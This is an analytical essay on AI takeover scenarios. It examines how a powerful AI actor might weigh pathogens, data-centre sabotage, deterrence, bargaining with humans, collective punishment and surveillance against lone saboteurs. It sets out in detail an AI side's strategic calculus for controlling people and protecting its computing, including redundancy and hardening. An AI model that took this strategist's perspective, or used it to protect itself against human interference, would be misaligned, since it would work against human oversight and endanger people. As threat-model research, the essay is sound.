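A biological attack would not damage an AI system that no longer needs workers, because a pathogen destroys nothing such a system needs in order to run. But if the system values people, it could consider the attack far worse than losing a data centre, which it could rebuild. It could therefore still have a reason to control everyone, which would be to protect humans from each other. How it would act would depend on what exactly it valued, since a system that cared only about the number of people alive would accept restrictions that one that cared about their freedom would reject.

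We can only guess whether powerful AI systems would care about people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if AI systems took over, about half of the people now living would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. It predicts that everyone would die if AI systems with effectively all the power had no reason, their own or imposed from outside, to keep humans alive, so its less pessimistic estimate depends on some such reason existing.

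The last possibility is an AI system that neither needs people nor values them. A pathogen would do it no direct harm and might even benefit it, because if most humans died, much of the share they held under a settlement would become available to the AI side. Such a system would have no reason of its own to prevent a pandemic, so the risk of one could not explain why it would control the population. Only physical and cyber attacks would threaten it.

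RAND treated isolated survivors as a major obstacle to extinction by disease, because an AI system would have to find and kill them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI system that had already taken control would not need to do so quickly. That seems right for a self-sufficient and indifferent system, because a few scattered communities would pose little danger to it and it could ignore them for centuries.

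If several AI systems shared power, some might still rely on human workers while others were self-sufficient. A pandemic would weaken the dependent systems relative to their self-sufficient rivals. The dependent systems would then have reason to guard against pathogens and to suspect that a rival had helped the person who released one.

A threat to release a pathogen could coerce an AI actor only if the actor needed or valued the potential victims. Even then, the blackmailer would have to prove that they had the weapon without helping anyone find them, and they could not prove that they would give it up once the AI actor complied. An AI actor that gave in might also face more threats from imitators.

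The companies and governments that run AI today need human workers and answer to customers or citizens, so a biological threat could affect them in every way it could affect an AI system. But a pandemic that shut down their data centres would already have killed or incapacitated so many people that losing AI would be a secondary problem. Governments have ample reason to prevent such a pandemic whether or not AI exists.

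## Redundancy, distribution and hardening of AI compute

No AI company is known to have lost computing capacity in the attacks and plots from 2020 to 2026, so no lone saboteur has yet tested the fourth premise, that the losses would be intolerable despite redundancy and hardening. A state came closer in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, two of them by direct hits. Whether an owner could tolerate the losses from smaller attacks depends on how the protective measures work, what they cost, and how many of them fail together.

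### What each measure protects

| Measure | How it works | Loss it prevents or shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | The owner runs more machines than the work needs, and the survivors take over | Interruption of service |
| Copies of the weights | Exact copies of the model sit in other places, some of them offline | Erasure of the model, and tampering if the owner keeps older versions |
| Training checkpoints | The developer saves the unfinished model at regular intervals | Loss of training work done before the last save |
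| Moving work between sites | Software sends users' requests to another site | Interruption when one site fails |
| Training across distant sites | Several sites train the same model and exchange results | Delay to a new model when one site fails |
| On-site power | Batteries cover the first minutes, then generators run until the fuel runs out | Interruption during a blackout |
| Spare parts | The owner stores equipment that takes long to order | Length of repairs |
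| Physical barriers | Walls, locks and guards slow an intruder until help arrives | Destruction by outsiders |
| Digital barriers | Restricted accounts, separate networks and code checks limit what an intruder can reach | Corruption, and shutdown from a distance |

Copying the weights is by far the cheapest of these measures. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive.

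Checkpoints matter because training takes a long time. Suppose a training run needs 100 days and a fire destroys the site on day 60. If the developer saved a checkpoint somewhere else every six hours, it loses at most six hours of work and has about 40 days of training left, or 80 days at a second site that is half as fast. If the only checkpoints burned with the building, the developer has to start again, which takes 200 days at the second site.

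Serving users and training a large model need different protection. A small group of chips can answer a user's question on its own, so a company can run thousands of identical copies of a model across many sites. When one site fails, users get slower answers or tighter usage limits until the company adds capacity. Users notice a failure within seconds, so the spare capacity has to be running already.

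Training uses a huge number of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fault in one part can halt the whole run, but a week's pause does no harm beyond the delay. To recover, the developer needs an off-site checkpoint and eventually another cluster of similar size, which is much harder to find than a small amount of spare data-centre capacity. In an emergency, a company could also stop training and use those chips to serve its users, so it can use some of its spare capacity for training in normal times.

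### Ten sites, of which eight are needed

Suppose a company has ten equal sites and needs eight of them to serve its users. Each site has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of losing exactly k sites is C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k sites out of ten. The service falls short if the company loses three or more sites. The chance of losing exactly three is 0.0112 percent, and the chance of losing more than three adds almost nothing, so the total is about 0.011 percent a year, or once in roughly 8,800 years.

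A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent sites. If such an event has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year and disables at least four sites, however many the company owns, the total risk rises to 0.51 percent a year, or about once in 200 years. The common cause accounts for 98 percent of that risk.

| Sites owned (eight needed) | Yearly risk of a shortfall, independent losses only | Yearly risk with the common cause added |
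|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| 9 | 0.34% | 0.84% |
| 10 | 0.011% | 0.51% |
| 11 | 0.0003% | 0.50% |

The first two spare sites cut the total risk by a factor of 16. The third barely reduces it further, and the company would do better to spend the money on making its sites less alike.

The calculation treats any three losses in the same year as simultaneous. If the company can repair a site in a month, three losses would have to fall close together to overlap, so the independent risk is far lower than the table shows; if repairs take two years, the risk is higher. The calculation also treats attacks as random events. A lone saboteur cannot be at three buildings on the same night, but members of a small cell could each attack a different one, and the losses would then have a common cause.

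Software can fail at many sites at once without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the losses at $5.4 billion to $10 billion. The affected computers had different owners, buildings and power supplies, but they all ran the same security software. Installing updates at one site first, and waiting before installing them at the rest, is a cheap defence against such failures, while running different software at different sites is a more expensive one.

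### How concentrated AI computing is

The AI industry has many more than ten sites, but some are enormous. The largest in November 2026 was one that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Next were a SpaceXAI site with about 946 MW and one that OpenAI uses with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch, a research group, estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The rough size of the top three sites is therefore clear, but their order is uncertain.

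Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, though it expects a lull until the second half of 2027. It counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, so a fire in one building would not necessarily stop the others, but a local blackout might.

Even so, no single site holds much of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch, the AI chips working worldwide at the end of March 2026 had the combined capacity of about 20.2 million Nvidia H100s. The largest site had the equivalent of about 690,000, or 3.4 percent. Destroying it completely, which no individual has come close to doing, would have left more than 96 percent of the world's capacity intact.

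The loss to one company could be much greater. In early June 2026, one leading developer had about half of its capacity in a single place, counting only the sites in Epoch's data where it was the sole listed user. That share probably overstates its dependence, because Epoch's data cover only about a quarter of the world's AI computing and the developer also rents machines elsewhere, but losing that capacity would still have been a serious setback.

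Geographic concentration adds to the risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that most data centre capacity is in the United States, while Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips. Chips already installed elsewhere would keep running during a war in Taiwan, but their owners would struggle to replace any they lost.

Companies have good commercial reasons to concentrate computing power at one large site. Larger sites make it easier to train more capable models, and a single site needs only one set of permits, power connections and specialist staff. The first gigawatt (1,000 MW) of a planned AI campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a $30 billion project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. If a site like that has a 1 percent yearly chance of total destruction, the expected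 loss is $300 million a year, or $1.8 billion over six years. If splitting it up added 10 percent, or $3 billion, to the cost, a company that cared only about its average costs would keep the single site, even if the split removed the danger entirely.

An AI system with rivals might decide differently. It could not insure against defeat, so it might pay far more than $3 billion to avoid a small chance of losing half its capacity at a bad moment.

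### Training one model in several places

If a developer could train a single model across several sites, it could have the safety of being spread out and the computing power of one large site, but communication between the sites makes this difficult. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different examples, and the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights before the next step begins. If two sites training a model with a trillion weights share a link carrying one terabit per second, sending a full set of changes (two terabytes) takes 16 seconds. If the computing for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend more than 60 percent of their time waiting.

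The sites can avoid most of the waiting by communicating less often. Each one trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps, and then they average their changes. They compute for 1,000 seconds and then send for 16, so the chips wait only 1.6 percent of the time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and the averaged model may learn less from each step.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried training a model across separate clusters with a method called DiLoCo. It matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though only on very small models. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents, but leading models of the time were much larger. In 2026, Epoch still described training clusters that join several campuses as uncommon, and said developers had demonstrated them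 only below the scale of the leading models.

The cost of spreading a leading-scale training run across sites is poorly known. *Guerre en Iran*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, explains that scattered chips communicate more slowly, so often the same budget buys less useful computing and training takes longer. The article doesn't quantify the difference.

Where training across several sites works, it also provides a backup. If one of four sites burned down, the other three would have recent copies of the model and could continue training more slowly. But this method also creates a new way to corrupt the model, because tampered changes from one site reach all the others at the next exchange. A developer would have to check what each site sends, which takes more time and computing.

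### The Gulf data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another after a local fire or power cut. The UAE region has three. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing two or more would be about 0.03 percent.

At the start of March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit two of AWS's three zones in the UAE. Another strike damaged a facility in Bahrain. The third UAE zone kept working, with some services disrupted, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. AWS said in a statement reported by Fortune (2026) that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from the firefighting did further damage. The usual recovery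 plans rely on zones backing each other up, so they failed when two went down at once, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. This was a common-cause failure, the kind that dominates the ten-site example, because the same enemy could reach all the zones even though a fire in one would not spread to the others.

Strikes continued until early April. By then AWS expected repairs to take several months, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* warned that a chip shortage could slow them down. In September AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Customers permanently lost data they had stored only there, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities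 left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

Customers with copies in other regions did much better. After the first strike on Bahrain, AWS advised everyone there to move their work elsewhere. Khaleej Times reports that most had done so by the time a second zone failed in April and took the region offline. Redundancy between distant regions therefore worked for customers who had paid for it and acted on the warning, even though redundancy within one region failed against a state.

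These were ordinary cloud services, such as storage and databases, and none of the accounts mentions the loss of an AI model. A lone saboteur also has no supply of drones and missiles. The repair time is the part of the episode that applies to individuals, because a fire can do lasting damage to a building full of delicate equipment whoever starts it. Some of these facilities were still not repaired after half a year.

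Anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the UAE will probably split its planned five-gigawatt campus, originally a single site of 26 square kilometres, into a network of data centres around the country. The redesign includes air defences and is also likely to include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Officials are considering putting some of the data centres underground or inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going ahead as planned and that it continually reviews the details against security and resilience standards. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost.

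### Hardening against people and against states

The most widely used scale for the security of AI developers comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The scale has five levels, defined by the attackers a developer can probably keep out. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, level 1 is enough to stop amateurs, level 3 is enough to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is enough to stop a state that has made the developer a priority target.

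On this scale, most of the lone attackers of recent years would count as amateurs. Defending against an employee with access to the servers would require level 3, even if the employee acted alone. AI tools could also move people up the scale. Stopping an amateur with a strong hacking model might take defences that a developer once reserved for professional criminals.

RAND designed the scale for the theft of weights and it covers little about fire, so a level 5 data centre could still burn down. Many of the same precautions also help prevent tampering and erasure, since a person who cannot reach the weights cannot alter or delete them. RAND has also proposed a very secure design for running finished models, which divides the system into isolated parts and lets data cross some boundaries in one direction only. The design limits connections, makes software hard for operators to change and allows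 few people inside. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* therefore recommends it mainly for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. Most companies would find it too restrictive for a popular chatbot.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features are impossible to add later. It also warns that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

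Hendrycks and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can shield a large data centre from a determined state. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors are a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They write that no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried data centre would also be hard to cool and even harder to expand, and insiders and hackers could still threaten it.

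Only some of this applies to individuals. A lone saboteur has no hypersonic missiles, so the expensive defenses against them are unnecessary. Walls and guards only have to delay an intruder until the police arrive. The warning about insiders and hackers applies much more, because those attacks depend on access and skill, which one person can have.

The three authors suggest that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, because they think the threat of sabotage would discourage any country from trying to dominate the others through AI. Barnett and Scher observe that this arrangement needs security strong enough to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors, but weak enough for countries to watch and sabotage one another. They think states can probably meet both requirements today, while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

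Such a middle level looks achievable against physical attacks. A guarded gate stops most individuals but not missiles, so a government could protect its data centres from lone saboteurs while leaving them exposed to rival states. This would be harder to achieve against cyberattacks, because a flaw that lets in a foreign intelligence service may also let in a private person with a good enough AI model.

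### The $20,000 attack

If a much-quoted claim is right, data centres are poorly protected even against cheap attacks. According to Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year.

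The published version of the report leaves out the details, which is responsible but means that outsiders cannot check the claim. The ratio also compares the cost of the attack with the value of the whole site, most of which would survive. If the owner writes off the $2 billion evenly over five years, an outage of six months to a year wastes $200 million to $400 million, or 10,000 to 20,000 times the cost of the attack. Lost customers would add to that. The imbalance is still huge, but such imbalances are common in sabotage, as when an arsonist uses a match to burn down a warehouse worth millions.

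The ratio does not show who could carry out the attack or how often it would work, and these matter more. Harris and Harris were mainly concerned with China, which can supply expertise that a private individual could not buy for $20,000. If only one attempt in 50 succeeded, each success would cost $1 million, and most of those who failed might be in prison.

Owners can partly control how long an outage lasts. Time reports that Harris and Harris expect deliveries of Chinese-made replacement parts to slow as competition over AI sharpens. Keeping the right parts in storage could shorten the repair by months and would cost very little compared with $200 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of the largest sites today in the tens of billions of dollars, far above $2 billion, so more is at stake than when the claim appeared, and more money is available to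 protect these sites.

### Losses that remain

Because AI computing is now so concentrated, one successful attack could put a very large site out of action for months. If the Gladstone claim is right, a cheap attack might be enough. The company that depended on the site would have to limit its users, postpone its next model, or both, and it could permanently lose any data without a distant copy. The model itself would survive, as would nearly all of the world's other AI computing. Such a loss would hurt the company, but the industry could absorb it. An AI system with rivals might not be able to, unless it had computing capacity in reserve.

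Spreading the same capacity over many more sites would make physical attacks much less damaging. Five successful attacks in a year, each on a different site, would remove half the capacity of a system with ten equal sites but only 0.5 percent of one with a thousand. However, at $5 million per site, guarding a thousand sites would cost $5 billion a year, compared with $50 million for ten. A sensible owner would probably guard most of the thousand sites lightly and accept losing a few.

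Dispersal would do little to protect against failures in things all the sites depend on. A flaw in shared software could disable a thousand sites as easily as ten, and every up-to-date copy of a corrupted model would have the same corruption. Replacement chips would still come from a handful of manufacturers, and a severe pandemic could keep technicians away from small sites as well as large ones. Dispersal would also make training slower or more expensive, at least with the methods developers have demonstrated so far.

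The fourth premise is therefore weak for physical attacks by one person, provided the owner pays for distant copies, spare capacity and spare parts. It is much stronger for a cyberattack on software that every site runs, because adding more sites doesn't help. The owner then has to rely on using different software across sites, keeping old copies of the model offline, and detecting the intrusion before it spreads everywhere.

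## Why agreements and threats do not bind lone actors

Spare capacity and guards limit the damage from an attack, but an AI actor would also want fewer attacks. States restrain one another with threats and agreements. The fifth premise is that neither would restrain a lone saboteur.

### What a threat needs

Deterring someone means making an attack look worse to them than holding back. Whoever makes the threat must be able to identify the attacker, and the attacker must have something they fear losing. The attacker must also believe that holding back will keep them safe, because someone who expects punishment either way gains nothing by obeying.

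Suppose a would-be attacker values success at B, has a probability q of achieving it, and would lose F if punished. Their chance of being punished is a if they attack and i if they are innocent, perhaps because the police arrest the wrong people. Holding back only lowers that chance from a to i, so the threat deters them if (a − i)F is greater than qB. If B is 300 and q is 0.1, an attack is worth 30 to them. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

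| Would-be attacker | a | i | F | Weight of the threat | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.01 | 100 | 59 | Holds back |
| Hard to identify | 0.2 | 0.01 | 100 | 19 | Attacks |
| Ready to die | 0.6 | 0.01 | 10 | 5.9 | Attacks |
| Expects mass arrests | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | Attacks |

The threat of prison could not have deterred Anthony Warner, who died in the explosion he caused in Nashville. An AI actor could threaten such a person's family, but relatives are usually innocent, so threatening them would undermine the promise to spare people who refrain from sabotage. Spite also makes deterrence harder. Clifton points out that a spiteful party minds its own losses in a conflict less, because it counts the other side's losses as a gain.

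Anonymity also weakens threats. Police never found out who was behind the drone sightings at Gatwick, and the FBI took about seven years to close in on its suspect in the anthrax letters.

Unlike a rebel army, a lone saboteur has no leaders who can negotiate a truce. An AI actor cannot make a private deal with a person it has not found. It can make a public promise, but the saboteur has to trust the AI to keep it.

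Buying off an attacker who has come forward could encourage others. In *The Strategies of Terrorism*, Kydd and Walter (2006) argue that governments that have given in to terrorists are more likely to be attacked again. One of their examples is Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in May 2000, which convinced the Palestinian group Hamas that Israeli resolve was weakening.

Many lone actors can still be deterred. Someone who strikes at night and hides their identity presumably wants to stay out of prison, and they have reason to fear being caught. Police have reportedly identified at least one culprit or suspect in each of the nine attacks and plots from 2020 to 2026, though unsolved cases attract less attention and may be missing from that list. The threat of prison evidently did not stop these people, but the record does not include the people it did stop. An attack rate of one American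 adult in 22 million a year could mean that the law deters nearly everyone, or that hardly anyone wants to attack.

Fear of failure may deter attackers whom the threat of punishment does not, since even someone ready to die usually wants their death to achieve something. If hardening cuts the chance of success in the example from 10 percent to 1 percent, the attack is worth only 3, and no one in the table attacks. Kydd and Walter recommend hardening partly because terrorists who cannot carry out most of their attacks cannot wear a government down. But some attackers will choose an easier target, and an AI actor cannot harden everything it depends on.

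### How much sabotage a settlement can bear

Some people would therefore attack no matter what they were threatened with. A settlement could survive them only if they did little enough damage. In the invented example, the two sides are in conflict over stakes worth 100. The AI side expects 85 from war and humans expect 2, so both prefer any settlement that gives the AI side between 85 and 98 and humans the rest.

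Let s be the AI side's expected loss from sabotage under the settlement, including what it spends on guards and investigations. If war would end the sabotage, the AI side needs a share of at least 85 + s to do as well from peace as from fighting. Humans will still concede no more than 98, so a settlement is possible only if s is at most 13. That is the total the two sides would lose by fighting, 10 for the AI side and 3 for humans. Avoiding those losses is the only benefit of peace, and sabotage reduces it.

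But war might not end the sabotage, because survivors would have more reason for revenge and less to lose. If the AI side would lose r to sabotage after a war, fighting is worth only 85 − r to it, and it will accept no less than 85 + s − r. A settlement is then possible as long as s − r is no more than 13.

| Sabotage under the settlement (s) | Sabotage after a war (r) | Least the AI side will accept | Most humans can get |
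|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85 | 15 |
| 5 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 13 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 105 | No settlement |
| 20 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 82 | 18 |

Sabotage reduces what humans can get from peace long before it causes a war, and this loss also falls on people who never attacked anyone. But if a war would leave behind more sabotage than a settlement would, humans can hold out for better terms than they could if there were no saboteurs.

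Recorded sabotage is far below the limit. The alleged $60 million loss at Shannon is 0.2 percent of the $30 billion cost of the first gigawatt of the planned campus in the UAE, so 65 such losses would equal 13 percent of the cost of that one project. A pathogen could reach the limit much faster. A 20 percent chance of a pandemic that caused the AI side a loss of 70, by killing workers it needed, would alone add 14 to s. The limit is also far lower when the AI side is overwhelmingly strong. It was 0.2 in the earlier example, where the AI side was almost certain to win.

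The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The AI side cares only about averages, and s covers the whole life of the settlement. Sabotage that costs 0.5 a year would reach the limit of 13 after 26 years.
- Sabotage hurts only the AI side. If it also costs humans h, as a blackout would, they will concede no more than 98 − h, and s + h must stay within 13.
- The AI side has no other way to reduce s. In practice it could spend some of the 13 on policing.
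- The amount of sabotage does not depend on how generous the settlement is.

The assumption about generosity matters most, because a harsh settlement would probably provoke more attacks. Suppose the AI side would lose 20 to sabotage if humans got 2, leaving it with 78; 12 if they got 5, leaving it with 83; 6 if they got 8, leaving it with 86; and 3 if they got 15, leaving it with 82. War is worth 85 to the AI side, so it would prefer only the settlement that gives humans 8 to war. A purely selfish AI side could therefore do better by offering humans four times the least they would accept.

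### How extremists discredit moderates

Even small attacks have helped to wreck peace talks, because they change what each side believes about the other. In *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), Kydd and Walter use a game-theoretic model to argue that extremist violence is usually strategic and exploits uncertainty between the moderates who are trying to negotiate. After an attack, the victims' side cannot tell whether the moderates on the other side were unable to stop it or chose not to.

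An attack does more harm to trust when the moderates look strong enough to have prevented it. Suppose an AI actor thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a human government sincerely wants peace. A strong, sincere government would let an attack through in 10 percent of years, and an insincere one in 60 percent. After one attack, the chance that the government is sincere falls to 0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 28 percent. If the government is so weak that attacks get through in 50 percent of years even when it is sincere, the same attack lowers the chance only to 66 percent.

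Kydd and Walter's main evidence comes from the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians. Between 1993 and 2001, Hamas concentrated its violence around six major events, including the signing of the first Oslo accord and the Cairo agreement. It also stepped up its attacks before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001, when the more conciliatory Labor Party was in power. Kydd and Walter write that the attacks were especially effective after the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat won an election in 1996, because he then looked strong enough to stop them and many Israelis concluded that he did not want to.

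The timing of the attacks fits the theory but does not prove that Hamas intended to discredit Arafat. A group that hated the accords might have attacked while they were in the news without any such plan. As a lasting organisation, Hamas could also time its attacks and repeat them, whereas a lone saboteur usually gets one attempt and may choose the date for private reasons.

The model gives a reason to expect less harm from lone attackers. No government can reliably stop one determined person who has told nobody, so an attack by such a person is weak evidence that the government is insincere. But this only helps if the AI actor can be sure that the attacker acted alone. And as human authorities get better at policing, each attack they miss looks more like one they deliberately allowed.

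A peace agreement can survive a terrible attack. In August 1998, a few months after the Good Friday Agreement, dissident republicans bombed the town of Omagh in the deadliest single attack of the Northern Ireland conflict, and the agreement held. Kydd and Walter accept that a settlement can go ahead despite continuing attacks when trust is high, though trust is rarely high after a long conflict. They recommend that outsiders monitor both sides and, better still, enforce the deal. No outsider could obviously do this between humans and AI systems, except perhaps another AI system.

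AI companies already face a small version of this problem. If one of them concluded from the attack on Sam Altman's home that lawful critics such as PauseAI secretly sided with the attacker, it would make the mistake that Kydd and Walter describe and lose the people best placed to calm others down.

### Groups that police themselves

A group can avoid such mistakes by dealing with its own violent members. Fearon, whose bargaining model opens this argument, studied this idea with David Laitin in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996). They wanted to know why neighbouring ethnic groups usually live in peace even though individuals have plenty of chances to cheat or attack strangers from the other group. People within a group know one another and can punish the culprit. Outsiders find this much harder because they often cannot tell who was responsible.

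Fearon and Laitin use a game-theoretic model to show two ways that peace between groups can hold, and give examples of both. One is fear of a spiral. People expect a quarrel between two individuals to spread quickly to both groups, so they take care not to start one. The other is in-group policing, in which a group restrains its own violent members so that outsiders do not punish the whole group. The victims' group ignores the offence because it expects the culprit's own group to find and punish the culprit.

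Fear of a spiral is a poor way to restrain lone saboteurs, because it has to deter everyone. Suppose any serious attack would set off a spiral, and people who can't be deterred carry out one such attack every ten years on average. The peace would then have a 37 percent chance of lasting ten years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting fifty. In-group policing works much better against the occasional fanatic, because an attack leads to the attacker's arrest rather than to war.

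Having each group police its own members would be harder between humans and AI systems than between neighbouring villages. The offenders in Fearon and Laitin's model mostly want some ordinary advantage, and their own community's disapproval harms them. Some lone attackers have withdrawn from any community and would hardly notice its disapproval. Humanity is also made up of thousands of communities that often dislike one another, rather than one group with its own elders and police.

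Outsiders in the model rely on the culprit's own group because they cannot identify offenders themselves. That reason may also disappear, since an AI system with access to cameras, messages and payments might have more information about a person than the neighbours do. But a plan that somebody has only mentioned over dinner leaves no such record, so people who know the attacker are better placed to discover it. In Warner's case, the failure came after a woman had warned the police about his bomb.

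In-group policing has to work in both directions, because rogue AI systems might harm humans. Humans would be even less able to identify the guilty machine than AI systems would be to identify the guilty human. The AI police forces that Goldstein imagines would protect ordinary AI systems from rogue AI agents. For humans to ignore an offence by an AI system, these forces would have to protect humans too.

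### What humans would want in return

Policing would be worth the effort. Suppose it cuts the loss from sabotage in the bargaining example from 12 to 4. The least the AI side will accept falls from 97 to 89, so the most that humans can get rises from 3 to 11. If policing uses up 2 of what humans get, both sides can still be better off.

How to share out the reward is less obvious. *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, a study of Israeli actions towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004, found that conciliatory actions were generally followed by less terrorism, and repressive ones by more terrorism or no change. *Dealing with the Devil* summarises related findings from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It adds that rewards worked especially well when they went to the terrorists' whole community, and that their effect built up over time. The results concern one conflict,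 and Israel may have been conciliatory at times when violence was already likely to fall.

The evidence on Palestinian attackers suggests that paying informers would be less useful to an AI actor than improving life for everyone around potential saboteurs. But those attackers mostly belonged to organisations that needed their community's support. A lone saboteur needs much less of it and could still carry out an attack if the community turned against violence. The main benefit would be that relatives and friends became more willing to speak up.

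Concessions can also be followed by more violence. The Basque separatist group ETA killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977, according to Duck of Minerva's *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2012). Spain granted the Basque region partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people over the next three years, about eleven times its earlier yearly rate. Spain was moving from dictatorship to democracy at the time, so autonomy was not the only change.

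*Conciliation, Counterterrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005) offers an explanation for why terrorist organisations become more violent after governments make concessions. Moderates accept the concessions and leave, so extremists take over. Governments make concessions anyway because the former terrorists then help them against those who are still fighting. The former terrorists help in order to protect their own deal, since a government that needs them has a reason to keep its promises.

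The same logic could give humans some security. An AI actor that depended on human tip-offs would have a reason to keep its word. Its promise would become less credible if it learned to manage without the tip-offs, or if they worked so well that no saboteurs were left. A lone saboteur has no former comrades who know their plans, so humans would have less to offer than ETA's moderates did, mostly the occasional warning from a relative, a colleague or a shopkeeper.

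Such people need to know what will happen after they speak. A mother might report her son if she expects him to get treatment or a fair trial, but protect him if she expects a machine to kill him. An AI actor that wanted her help might have to leave arrests and trials to human authorities, and accept that they would sometimes free a person it considered dangerous.

### Collective punishment

A cruder way to get cooperation is to threaten the whole community. If everyone suffers after an attack, everyone has a reason to stop the attacker. This is the strongest argument for collective punishment, and the threat can work on people who know something about the attacker and would otherwise stay silent.

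Threatening collective punishment easily defeats its own purpose, however. Suppose an AI actor has threatened to impose a loss of 10 on everyone in a district after any attack. A woman there thinks her neighbour has a 10 percent chance of carrying out an attack, and that reporting him would cut the chance to 2 percent. Reporting him would then reduce her expected loss by 0.08 × 10 = 0.8. But if the AI actor tends to treat a suspect's acquaintances as accomplices, and she sees a 20 percent chance of suffering the same loss of 10 for having known him, reporting him would also add an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she will keep quiet.

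Punishing a larger group weakens a person's incentive to report a saboteur. If the AI actor would punish all of humanity after any attack, and there is a 90 percent chance that somebody else will attack anyway, her report is worth only 0.08 to her. Threats against a small district give people more reason to act, but an AI actor that chose the wrong district would punish people who could not have prevented the attack.

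Collective punishment also serves some attackers' aims. Kydd and Walter describe a strategy of provocation, in which terrorists try to goad a government into harming civilians in order to turn moderates against it. Spain's repression of the Basque community after ETA's attacks turned many Basques against the government, including some who did not condone the attacks. A government that could have punished only the guilty but chose not to also shows how little it cares about everyone else. An AI system with excellent surveillance could not claim that it was unable to identify the guilty.

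Kydd and Walter add that provocation works only on governments capable of moderate brutality. A government that will never punish the innocent cannot be provoked, and one willing to commit genocide would destroy the people the terrorists hope to win over. An AI system that neither needed nor valued humans might resemble the genocidal government, and the prospect of losing human cooperation would not restrain it.

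The ability to make binding threats might even be dangerous. Clifton warns that parties with more credible commitments may commit to threats more often, which could increase the losses from conflict. An AI system might bind itself to destroy a town after every attack, believing that nobody would be mad enough to attack. A person who hated both the AI system and the town could then attack the system to get the town destroyed.

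### Why an excluded population might not help

All of this assumes that people want the settlement to last. If it left them with a small share and no political say, many might see a saboteur as a hero and an informer as a traitor. Even those who disapproved of the attack could see it as the AI system's problem. Threats would give them a reason to obey, but an AI actor can't easily punish people for not reporting a suspicion it doesn't know they had.

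Lone saboteurs are easier to inform on than organised groups in one respect, because they could not frighten a whole region into silence. Kydd and Walter describe how insurgents in Algeria massacred thousands of villagers they suspected of changing sides. A person acting alone could take revenge on one informer at most.

An AI actor could probably expect plenty of human help against attacks that endanger people, but much less against those that harm only machines. Almost anyone would report a neighbour who was growing a deadly pathogen, however much they hated the AI systems, because their own children could die. Far fewer would report one who planned to burn down a data centre at night, when nobody was inside.

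## Targeted surveillance and preemption

A tip from a relative helps only if someone acts on it in time, and some attackers will tell no one their plans. The sixth premise is that targeted responses would miss too many attackers. This depends on how well an AI actor can find a few dangerous people among millions, and on how much harm those it misses can do.

### Watching and coercing

"Targeted" can describe whom a system watches or whom it acts against. A bank's software checks every customer's payments for fraud, but the bank freezes only a few accounts. During a curfew, police confine a whole town without watching anyone in particular.

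| | Acts against a few people | Acts against everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Watches a few people | A detective follows a suspect and arrests him | Police impose a curfew after a riot |
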